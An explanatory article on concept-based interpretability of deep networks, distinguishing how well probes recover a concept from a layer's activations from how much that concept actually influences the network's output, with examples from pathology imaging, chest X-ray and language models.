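# Separating concept encoding from concept influence in explanations of deep network decisions

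## What does it mean to explain a network's decision by a concept inside it?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a microscope image, into an output, such as the probability that the image contains a tumour. It uses millions of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps come from training on examples, so nobody writes down a rule that a person could consult. People who build or rely on these networks have therefore looked for ways to explain their outputs. Some explanations use concepts, which are properties that people can name and label or measure in an input, such as stripes, the area of cell nuclei, or a patient's age. A pathologist might learn from such an explanation that a network classified a piece of tissue as tumour largely because its nuclei were big.

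An explanation that attributes a network's decision to nuclei size is true only if the network encodes information about nuclei size and its output depends on that information. A network can encode the information without its output depending on it. Researchers measure encoding and influence with different methods, though some then multiply the results into a single importance score.

### Layers, activations and directions

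A network computes in layers, and each layer calculates new numbers from those the previous layer produced. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. *Concept-based explanations*, a University of Washington lecture by Chen, Covert and Lee (2022), gives the conventional account of an image network: the input layer holds pixels, the first layer detects edges, the next layers find parts, the highest layers detect objects, and the last layer classifies the image.

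To study one layer, a researcher splits the network at that layer. The part up to the split turns the input *x* into an activation *a*(*x*). The rest of the network, called the head *h*, turns the activation into a prediction, so the output is *h*(*a*(*x*)). The head may be one layer or a dozen, depending on where the split is. In much of current medical imaging, different people train the two parts. A developer releases a large general-purpose network, called a foundation model, and others train their own small heads on its activations.

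An activation with *m* numbers is a point in a space of *m* dimensions. A direction in that space specifies the proportions in which the numbers change. With two numbers, the direction (1, 0) raises only the first, and (0.6, 0.8) raises both. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed looking for concepts as directions. For the concept "striped", they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, compute a layer's activation for each, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The concept does not have to be a label the network learned to predict, and some of their experiments used only about 30 pictures found with a search engine.

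Researchers look for directions because single numbers in an activation are often hard to interpret. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that individual neurons frequently respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The idea that a direction can represent a concept has good support for some concepts. Simple linear models recover many properties from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can shift a model's behaviour as intended. However, in some well-documented cases, a network represents something along a curve or across several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Failing to find a direction for a concept therefore does not show that the network lacks the concept.

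### From pixels to concepts

The older and still very common way to explain an image classifier is to attribute its output to pixels. The analyst computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then draws the results over the image as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

A heatmap is not quite enough to explain the classifier in *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020), a standard image network fine-tuned on more than 40,000 small patches from breast cancer slides. The network separated tumour from non-tumour patches with about 92% accuracy. If a heatmap for one patch highlights a cluster of nuclei, a pathologist knows where the important pixels are. But the size of the nuclei, their texture and the colour of the dye all sit in those same pixels, and the heatmap can't show which of them mattered. Chen and colleagues raise the same difficulty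 in their lecture. A heatmap also applies to only one picture, so drawing a conclusion about a whole class means going through the pictures by hand, as Kim and colleagues point out.

Pathologists grade breast tumours partly by how abnormal the nuclei look, and they would like to know whether the network relies on the same signs. Graziani and colleagues start with questions of this kind, such as whether the shape of the nuclei is relevant to the classification as tumour, or whether changes in colour leave the result unaffected, as expected. They then measure each concept. For nuclei area, they count the pixels inside hand-drawn outlines of the nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue. From these patches they find the direction in activation space along which area increases, and compute how the output changes as the activation moves in that direction. The resulting explanation has one number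 per concept, rather than one per pixel, as in a heatmap.

To explain a decision by a concept, the analyst has to find the concept inside the network before testing it. Unlike pixels, which are given, a direction for "nuclei area" is an estimate and may be a bad one.

### Encoding and influence

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, distinguish the question of what information is present in a network from the question of what information the network uses.

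*Encoding* is how well a stated probe can recover a concept from a layer's activations on a stated dataset. A probe is a simple model trained to predict the concept from the activations. For a measured concept such as area, the usual result is R², the share of the measure's variance that the probe predicts. The definition includes the probe and dataset because a more flexible probe may recover more from the same activations, and a concept may be easier to recover from one hospital's images than from another's.

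*Influence* concerns the network's use of a concept. It is how much the network's output changes when someone changes the concept's representation, either by taking an infinitesimal step along a direction or by removing or replacing part of the activation.

The head plays no part in the measurement of encoding. A researcher could delete it, or swap it for one that diagnoses a different disease, and every probe would score the same. A probe's accuracy therefore cannot show whether a prediction depends on the concept. Graziani and colleagues state that R² measures a concept's presence in the activations, not its influence on a decision. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that probes and CAVs, without an added intervention, give no causal evidence about a concept's role in the computation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) traces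 this warning to work from 2021, in which researchers removed a property from a model's activations and observed the model's behaviour. They concluded that ordinary probing performance did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

### An example with two numbers

Take a layer whose activation has only two numbers, (size, stain). The first is the average size of the nuclei in a patch and the second is how dark the dye is. The head computes a tumour score:

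output = 2 × size + 0 × stain

A patch with activation (3, 1) gets a score of 6. A patch with the same nuclei and much darker dye, (3, 5), also gets 6. A patch with larger nuclei, (4, 1), gets 8.

A probe for stain can read the second number and predict stain without error, so its R² is 1. But stain has zero influence, because raising the second number by 1 or by 100 doesn't change the score. Size is also encoded perfectly, and it has an influence of 2 points of score per unit. Ranking the two concepts by encoding would miss this difference and place them equal.

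Correlation with the output also doesn't reliably show which concept influences the score. Suppose the hospital that sends the most advanced tumours also uses the darkest dye, and the dataset contains the activations (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), which give scores of 4, 6 and 8. Stain is now perfectly correlated with the score, even though the head still multiplies it by zero. We can discover that stain has no influence only by changing it while holding size fixed.

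Stain has zero influence only in the sense that changing the stain number in the activation, with the size number held fixed, doesn't change the score. If a darker dye in the laboratory also caused the earlier layers to overestimate the size of nuclei, the size number would rise, and so would the score. The zero is also specific to this head. A new head trained on data in which dark dye goes with tumours might compute 1.5 × size + 0.5 × stain. The activations would encode stain exactly as before, but stain would now influence the score.

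Real pathology models closely resemble the example in what they encode. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested how well a simple classifier could use the activations of ten foundation models to identify which of five medical centres an image came from. Centres differ in their staining procedures, among other things. The highest accuracy for any model was 0.993, compared with 0.83 for identifying the type of cancer from the same model's activations. They also found signs that the encoded centre influences predictions. When a nearest-neighbour classifier on that model's activations named the wrong cancer, the closest misleading neighbour came from the same centre as the image in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

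How much of this reaches a diagnosis depends on what comes after the foundation model. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained heads on slides from two centres, gradually strengthening the link between centre and diagnosis, and always tested them on slides with no such link. Accuracy generally fell as the link in the training data grew stronger, by an amount that varied with the foundation model, the dataset and the method for pooling patches into a slide-level prediction. So stain usually has some influence on the diagnosis, and nobody can determine how much from the activations alone.

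### Four combinations

Encoding and influence are both matters of degree, but their extremes combine into four cases. An auditor (anyone who has to judge the model from outside) would draw a different conclusion from each.

| Case | Example | What an auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | Size, in the two-number network | The output depends on the concept. Whether it should is a question for the domain: nuclei size is a medical sign, the brand of dye is not. |
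| Encoded and unused | Stain, in the same network | This head's output does not depend on the concept at this layer. The finding lapses if someone retrains the head or uses the activations for another task. |
| Used but poorly read by the probe | A concept that the head computes from a combination of numbers | The low probe score clears nothing. The auditor needs a different probe, a different layer or a direct intervention. |
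| Neither | The patient's height, if neither number carries any trace of it | There is no sign of reliance at this layer, as far as the probe and the intervention could detect it. |

A network's output can depend on a concept that a linear probe reads poorly. For example, suppose the activation is two numbers, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the concept is their product. Neither number alone gives any information about the product, and no weighted sum of the two is correlated with it, so a linear probe gets an R² of zero. Yet the output of a head that multiplies the two numbers depends completely on the concept.

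Huang and Chang found both mismatched cases in one trained network, a vision transformer that counts simple shapes in synthetic images. A vision transformer keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image. In the final layers, probes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the vectors of patches that contain a shape, yet replacing those vectors with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on the same patches, but moving one vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The model is small and the task is artificial, but the results show that claims about whether a concept is encoded or used need to specify the layer.

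From a low probe score alone, an auditor can't tell which of the last two rows of the table applies. Graziani and colleagues had this problem with two of their six concepts, the eccentricity of the nuclei and a topological measure called the Euler number. Both had a low R² with wide confidence intervals, so the researchers dropped them as unsuited to the task. Dropping them was sensible, since testing influence along a badly estimated direction would have meant little, but it does not establish that the classifier ignores how elongated nuclei are.

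### Trusting a model and repairing it

People who assume that a model uses a concept because it encodes it may reject a sound model or spend effort removing harmless information. They may also approve a model that relies on a concept they were worried about if they take a weak probe result to mean that the model doesn't use it.

In medicine, the concepts that raise concern are often demographic. Foundation models for eye photographs and chest X-rays encode the patient's age and sex. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, argues that before such a model helps decide who gets a referral, an auditor needs to know whether its disease predictions use that information and, if so, why. Showing that they use it doesn't explain why. For example, glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. If removing age from the activations makes glaucoma detection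 worse, the model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, in which case healthy older patients will get false alarms. Or the removal may have taken out some genuine signs of disease along with age. The drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first calls for a repair.

A repair also has to act on the cause of the harm. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) studied two harms in chest X-ray models. The models wrongly labeled sick patients healthy more often in some age groups than in others, and an attacker could work out whether a given patient was in the training data. Erasing the sex, race and age information that a linear probe can read narrowed the gaps between age groups but did not change the privacy leak. The leak depended largely on the size of the head and how long it was trained. On the activations of one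 foundation model, an attack scored 0.907 against a larger head and 0.694 against a linear one (0.5 is guessing), although the two heads had similar diagnostic performance.

Generic clean-up can also harm performance. Carretero and colleagues tried a standard correction that removes differences between centres from the activations. It lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations, although the average loss was small, at 0.63 percentage points. They suspect that in some settings the correction removes information needed for the diagnosis.

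The same problem arises with language models, where a developer might use a probe for truthfulness to choose which parts of the activations to edit. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into separate features and switched groups of them off. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Switching off groups of the same size that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and random groups flipped 1%. Switching off the probe-only features did change the probe's reading, so a developer who edited them would see the truthfulness measurement change while the model's answers stayed mostly the same.

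## How is the encoding of a concept measured?

An analyst measures encoding by training a probe on some activations and scoring it on others. For a yes-or-no concept such as "striped", the probe is a classifier, and its weights give a concept activation vector, or CAV. For a concept with a numerical measure, such as nuclei area, the probe is a regression, and its weights give a regression concept vector, or RCV. The score can change a lot with choices that have nothing to do with the network.

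### Fitting a concept activation vector

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, follow a typical recipe. They took ResNet50, a widely used image network, and 148 concepts for everyday objects such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each concept, they ran 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it through the network and saved the activations of a late layer. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a picture with activation *a* contains the concept:

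probability = σ(*v* · *a* + *b*)

The inner product *v* · *a* multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts the sum, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the *v* and *b* that minimise

loss = −[average of log σ(*v* · *a* + *b*) over pictures with the concept] − [average of log(1 − σ(*v* · *a* + *b*)) over pictures without it]

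The loss falls as the probe gives higher probabilities to the first group and lower ones to the second. The CAV is *v* divided by its length, so only the direction remains.

Accuracy on the 100 training pictures is uninformative. The probe classified all of them correctly for each of the 148 concepts, because the activations contain far more numbers than there are pictures. In a space of 99 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any set of 100 points, even if their labels are random. The analyst therefore needs held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on pictures not used to fit the probe. On 100 new pictures with each object and 100 without, the average was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

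Perfect separation also means that many different boundaries fit the training pictures equally well, and the fitting software settles on one of them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that two common training algorithms lead to noticeably different weights. A CAV also varies with the random pictures that the analyst contrasts with the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that this variance falls roughly as 1/*N* for *N* random pictures, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many pictures.

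### Fitting a regression concept vector

Nuclei area has no natural boundary between "present" and "absent". Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the classifier with a linear regression. If *c*(*x*) is the measured area in patch *x*, the model is

*c*(*x*) = *v* · *a*(*x*) + error

Ordinary least squares picks the *v* that minimises the sum of squared errors over the measured patches. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and minimises

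Σ (*c*(*x*) − *v* · *a*(*x*))² + λ‖*v*‖²

where ‖*v*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the analyst chooses λ. A larger λ makes the weights smaller and usually more stable. As with a CAV, dividing *v* by its length gives the direction, which points towards activations of patches with larger nuclei.

The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

where *ĉ* is the prediction and *c̄* the mean of the measured values. Suppose three new patches have areas of 10, 20 and 30, and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared distances from the mean to 200, so R² is 0.96. A probe that predicts 20 every time scores 0. One that gets the order backwards and predicts 30, 20 and 10 scores −3. Negative values are common on new data, and they mean that the probe did worse than a constant guess.

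The constant guess can be the mean of either the training data or the new data. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), which predicts brain recordings from language model activations, uses the training mean. This treats the new data as "unseen" more strictly, since nobody knows their mean in advance. The two baselines differ when, for example, the new data come from a hospital whose patients have larger nuclei on average.

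### Pooling, adjustment and ridge

An image network's convolutional layers produce a stack of grids, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the picture. The analyst can flatten the stack into one long list, which may contain millions of numbers and represents the same pattern in two places as two unrelated variables. Alternatively, the analyst can pool each grid into a single number, either its maximum or its average.

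Graziani and colleagues tried all three on their breast cancer network, using the same 300 patches. The table gives R² for nuclei area at layers from the first convolutional layer (conv1) to one near the output (res5a).

| Layer | No pooling | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| res2a | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| res3a | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| res4a | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
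| res5a | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

At res3a, the same network and patches give an R² for area of 0.43 with flattened activations and 0.03 with average-pooled ones. At res5a, pooling raises R² for area and for the three retained texture concepts. The choice therefore affects conclusions about where a network encodes a concept. Using flattened activations, Graziani and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the network had learned almost all of their concepts in its early layers. The average-pooled results alone would suggest that area appears late. Perhaps the early layers carry information about area in the spatial arrangement of simple patterns, which averaging discards, but the R² values alone can't confirm that.

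Least squares has another problem with 300 patches. Each additional number in the activation gives the regression another chance to fit noise. With 64 numbers per patch, as at conv1 after pooling, a regression on pure noise would have an expected R² of 64/299, or about 0.21, on the patches used to fit it. Adjusted R² corrects for this. For *n* examples and *p* numbers per activation, it is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1)

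For area at conv1 with max pooling, R² is 0.34, and the adjustment roughly halves it, to 1 − 0.66 × 299/235 = 0.16. For the texture measure contrast, R² drops from 0.24 to 0.04. Graziani and colleagues found much smaller corrections, about 0.01, in a second application with more than 2,000 photographs of premature babies' retinas.

The formula for adjusted R² does not work when the activation has more values than there are examples, so Graziani and colleagues do not report it for the deeper layers of the breast cancer network. Held-out R² can still be used in that case, and it needs no adjustment because a probe that has fitted noise will predict new patches badly.

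Ridge regression reduces the problem during fitting. For the average diameter of retinal blood vessels at one layer, ridge raised R² from 0.54 to 0.63 without pooling and from 0.73 to 0.81 with average pooling. Graziani and colleagues searched for λ over a range from 0 to a million. An analyst should choose λ on data not used for the final score, or the score will be too high.

Different directions can also predict a concept equally well, so a good R² doesn't identify the right one. If two numbers in an activation both track nuclei area perfectly, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all predict area equally well. Likewise, in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025), a physics study that predicts how particles move in glassy materials, the weights changed greatly as λ varied over several orders of magnitude, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. *Molecules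 Meet Language* (2026), on a network that generates molecules, recommends ridge for predicting a property stably but uses ordinary least squares to find a direction along which to move the activations. A good R² also doesn't show whether a direction is suitable for testing the concept's influence.

### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

The simplest control for a held-out score is to shuffle the labels, so that each patch gets the nuclei area of another patch, and run the whole procedure again. R² on unseen data should be zero or below. Graziani and colleagues found this with random concept values on a network that classifies handwritten digits, where the real concepts had an R² between 0.91 and 0.95. A clearly positive score on shuffled labels would point to a fault, such as overlap between the training and test data.

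*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict the tag only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which the paper calls selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. The neural network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode part of speech, because it did nearly as well on a task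 that required memorisation.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

There is some dispute about the control task's design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model only has to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is still used, however. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept's decodability as the real score minus the control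 score, for both accuracy and held-out R².

Several image patches often come from one patient, so a probe can estimate nuclear size by identifying the patient and reproducing the rough size of that patient's nuclei in the training data. Keeping all of a patient's patches on the same side of the train-test split prevents this. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images* (2026) uses similar grouped splits with ridge probes and repeats them with three random seeds.

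Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe has found a real relationship between activations and a concept, but not whether training created that relationship. Testing that requires a network with the same architecture and random weights. Random weights scramble an input but don't necessarily destroy the information in it, so a probe can often recover much of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar artefact in the language model BERT with random weights. A simple probe on the activations for 300 film-review sentences predicted their sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

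A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, ran this control on continuous measures. Their network builds molecules step by step, and ridge probes recovered properties such as size, polarity and drug-likeness from its activations. Probes on an untrained copy did essentially as well on every property, and their score for drug-likeness was within 0.005 of the score for the trained network. They concluded that the probes mostly reflected the architecture and the way it receives information about atoms. They also ran the same probes on simple chemical descriptors without a network, which is an easy check on how well the input alone predicts each property.

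The trained network still encodes drug-likeness in the sense used here even if its result matches the untrained network's, and a head could still use that information. But the analyst can't then claim that the network learned to represent drug-likeness.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can completely miss a concept such as the product of two numbers. An obvious response to a low score is to try a more flexible probe, which sometimes does much better. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could use the activations of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to predict its final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe got 31.85% right, while an attention probe, which can weigh and combine the activations of many words, got 87.98%. The linear probe's score alone would have suggested that the answer was almost absent from the activations.

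However, flexibility makes a high score harder to interpret. With enough training data, a sufficiently flexible probe can compute any property that the activations still determine, even one that takes much further computation to extract. At the extreme, a probe on raw pixels could be a complete tumour detector. Hewitt and Liang found a milder form of this problem in their neural network probe. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

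It seems best to report both a linear probe and one with a hidden layer, each with its own control. If they agree, the choice between them matters little. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models trained on formal tasks such as tracking nested brackets, a linear probe reached only 0.560 for one property and a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.525, so the restriction to a linear probe does not by itself explain the low score.

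### The choice of probe dataset

The pictures used to fit a probe usually come from whichever dataset has labels for the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene-classification network, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal. The probes worked well on both, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. AUC is the chance that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random one without it.

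The directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only about 0.08 across the 32 concepts. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock", even though the rock directions had AUCs of 92.6% and 82.8%. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Some of the disagreement probably has the same cause as in the glass study, namely that many directions predict about equally well. In either case, "the network's direction for rock" is not well defined unless the dataset is specified.

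Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well a linear model could learn the concepts from the activations of a general-purpose image network, and compared this with how well the scene classifier had learned its own classes. On a precision measure that corrects for how common each label is, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. In one case, an explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts some doubt on the idea that the network first detects the fixtures and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, though they add that this doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

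### Accurate probes that respond to the background

A probe can pass all the controls so far and still detect the wrong concept. Most pictures of horses contain grass, so a grass detector would score well as a horse probe on any ordinary test set.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested for this by deliberately building bad probes. For "horse", they fitted a normal CAV and collected the horse-free pictures that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other horse-free pictures, so it never saw a horse in training. Across 148 objects, probes built this way averaged 74% when tested on finding the actual object, against 81% for the normal ones. The average cosine similarity between the normal and bad probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects that share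 a setting.

Some of this overlap may come from the objects rather than the background. A truck that the probe classifies as a car also has wheels, which a car probe can reasonably detect. Two further tests separate the object from its surroundings more directly. In one, the researchers kept the object and replaced the rest of the picture with a random background. In the other, they divided the probe's output among positions in the picture and calculated the share of positive contributions that fell inside the object's outline, which they call the segmentation score. The table compares the standard probe with one trained to match the outlines of objects, each with and without pooling.

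| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAV | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Standard CAV, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Trained on outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Trained on outlines, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The standard probe's accuracy falls from 83% to 55%, only a little better than guessing, and only 16% of its positive evidence comes from the object. The probe trained on outlines has much lower ordinary accuracy but does better on both other tests, so choosing the probe with the highest accuracy would have selected the one that depends more on background.

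Part of the drop may come from how unusual the pictures look, such as a cut-out horse on a random background. The segmentation score also depends on the object's size. Evidence spread evenly over the picture would score the fraction of the picture that the object fills, which is as little as 1% for some objects. Still, the visualisations agree with the scores. Probes for "car" respond to road, and probes for "building" often respond to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

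If large nuclei in the 300 patches tend to occur with crowded tissue or a dark stain, a regression for nuclei area might detect crowding or staining instead. A high R² would not distinguish between these possibilities. To separate them, the analyst would need patches in which area varies while density and stain stay fixed.

### What a high or low score supports

According to *Excess Separability* (2026), researchers broadly agree that a probe's accuracy means little without a stated control, and that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. A high score therefore supports only a narrow claim. For the breast cancer network, one could report that a least-squares probe on max-pooled activations at res5a accounts for 60% of the variance in nuclei area across patches from one dataset, and then give the scores for shuffled areas and an untrained copy of the network. The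 claim that the network understands nuclei size goes well beyond these results.

A low score supports even weaker conclusions than a high one because it has several possible causes. The concept may be absent from the layer, or the probe may have been too simple, the patches too few, the pooling unsuitable or the measurements noisy. In the 2018 experiments, R² for the Euler number averaged about zero and varied widely between repetitions, and Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller suggested that the fitted directions might be random.

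Neither result shows whether the tumour score depends on nuclei area. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies a mismatch between measurement and claim when researchers report a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it. Testing for that dependence requires a measurement that includes the head.

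## How is the influence of a concept on the decision measured?

Researchers can measure a concept's influence by taking an infinitesimal step along its direction, taking a longer step, removing the concept, or copying in a value from another input. These changes can have very different effects on the head's output, even for the same input.

Suppose a head outputs max(0, size − 3), where size is the nuclei size in a patch. A patch with a size of 2 gets an output of 0. The average size in the dataset is 3.5.

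| Change to the activation | New size | Change in output | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal step (sensitivity) | Just above 2 | 0 | The response to a very slight change |
| Step of length 2 (finite shift) | 4 | 1 | The response to a change of a stated length |
| Replacement by the average (erasure) | 3.5 | 0.5 | The effect of withholding this patch's size from the head |
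| Value from a patch of size 6 (patching) | 6 | 3 | The effect of giving the patch another patch's size |

All four results are correct, so a report of influence has to include the change that produced it.

### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

For a head *h*, an activation *a*(*x*) and a concept direction *v* of length 1, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = lim [*h*(*a*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*(*x*))] / ε as ε → 0, which equals ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

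The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the output changes as each number in the activation rises. The earlier two-number network has a tumour score of 2 × size + 0 × stain, so its gradient is (2, 0) for every patch. The sensitivity is 2 for the size direction (1, 0) and 0 for the stain direction (0, 1). A badly fitted stain direction such as (0.6, 0.8) would have a sensitivity of 1.2, only because it points partly towards size.

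Kim and colleagues turn these derivatives into a score for a whole class, in a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV:

TCAV score = (number of the class's inputs with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of the class's inputs)

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. Four pictures with sensitivities of 5, 5, 5 and −0.01 score 0.75, and so do four with 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5, although the average effect is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include magnitude.

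The loss of magnitude matters most near the output. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that if the head is linear, a step in a fixed direction has the same effect on every input. The TCAV score is then 0 or 1, however small the effect. They also observed more extreme scores in layers closer to the output, where the head is closer to linear. Kim and colleagues found that the score linking a race concept to the class "ping-pong ball" increased towards the final layers, and some of that increase may be due to the head becoming closer to linear.

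Averaging derivatives takes their magnitudes into account. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define the influence of one number in an activation as the derivative of the output with respect to it, averaged over a distribution of inputs. The analyst chooses both the distribution and the output, which might be the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". They used this measure to reduce an image network, keeping only the most influential units in one layer. The reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaw pictures, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% for a version that kept the most active units. A unit's activity was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the output.

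However, the size of a derivative depends on units. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a layer with two numbers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and an output of 10*a*₁ + *a*₂. One concept equals 100*a*₁ and the other equals *a*₂. Raising the first concept by one unit increases *a*₁ by 0.01, which adds 0.1 to the output. Raising the second by one unit adds 1. But the sensitivities along directions of length 1 are 10 and 1, which reverses the ranking. If *v* is left unscaled, dividing ∇*h* · *v* by the squared length of *v* gives the change in output per unit of concept. Bai and colleagues found that this correction made little difference in the trained networks they tested.

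They also show that a concept's effect depends on which other concepts stay fixed. Suppose the output is *a*₁ + *a*₂, the first concept is *a*₁, and the second is *a*₁ + 0.1*a*₂. Considered alone, the first concept has a positive effect. But if the second stays constant, raising *a*₁ by 1 forces *a*₂ down by 10, and the output falls by 9. Correlated concepts such as nuclei size and crowding could cause the same problem.

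The TCAR score has a similar name to TCAV, but its calculation does not use the network's head, so it measures the overlap between a class and a concept rather than the concept's influence on the decision. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object that a layer may separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras with flat boundaries even though no single flat boundary separates the striped animals from the plain ones. They therefore represent a concept by a region of activation space, which can have a curved boundary. TCAR is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside that region.

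### Testing against random concepts

Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV against different batches of random pictures, typically 500 times, and compute a TCAV score each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value at which positive and negative sensitivities are equally common. In one layer, the test removed CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras.

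"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tests TCAV in a case where the right answer can be estimated. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and the share of wrong captions varied between networks. Each network's accuracy on test pictures without captions gave an estimate of how much it relied on the picture rather than the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the TCAV score for the picture concept rose along with accuracy on pictures without captions. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

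This is good evidence that TCAV can detect a strong dependence, but it does not show how often the method reports a dependence that isn't there. Pfau and colleagues tested colours on the class "apron" and textures on "great white shark", pairings they chose because a connection seemed unlikely. Using the t-test, they found a significant effect in every layer they tried.

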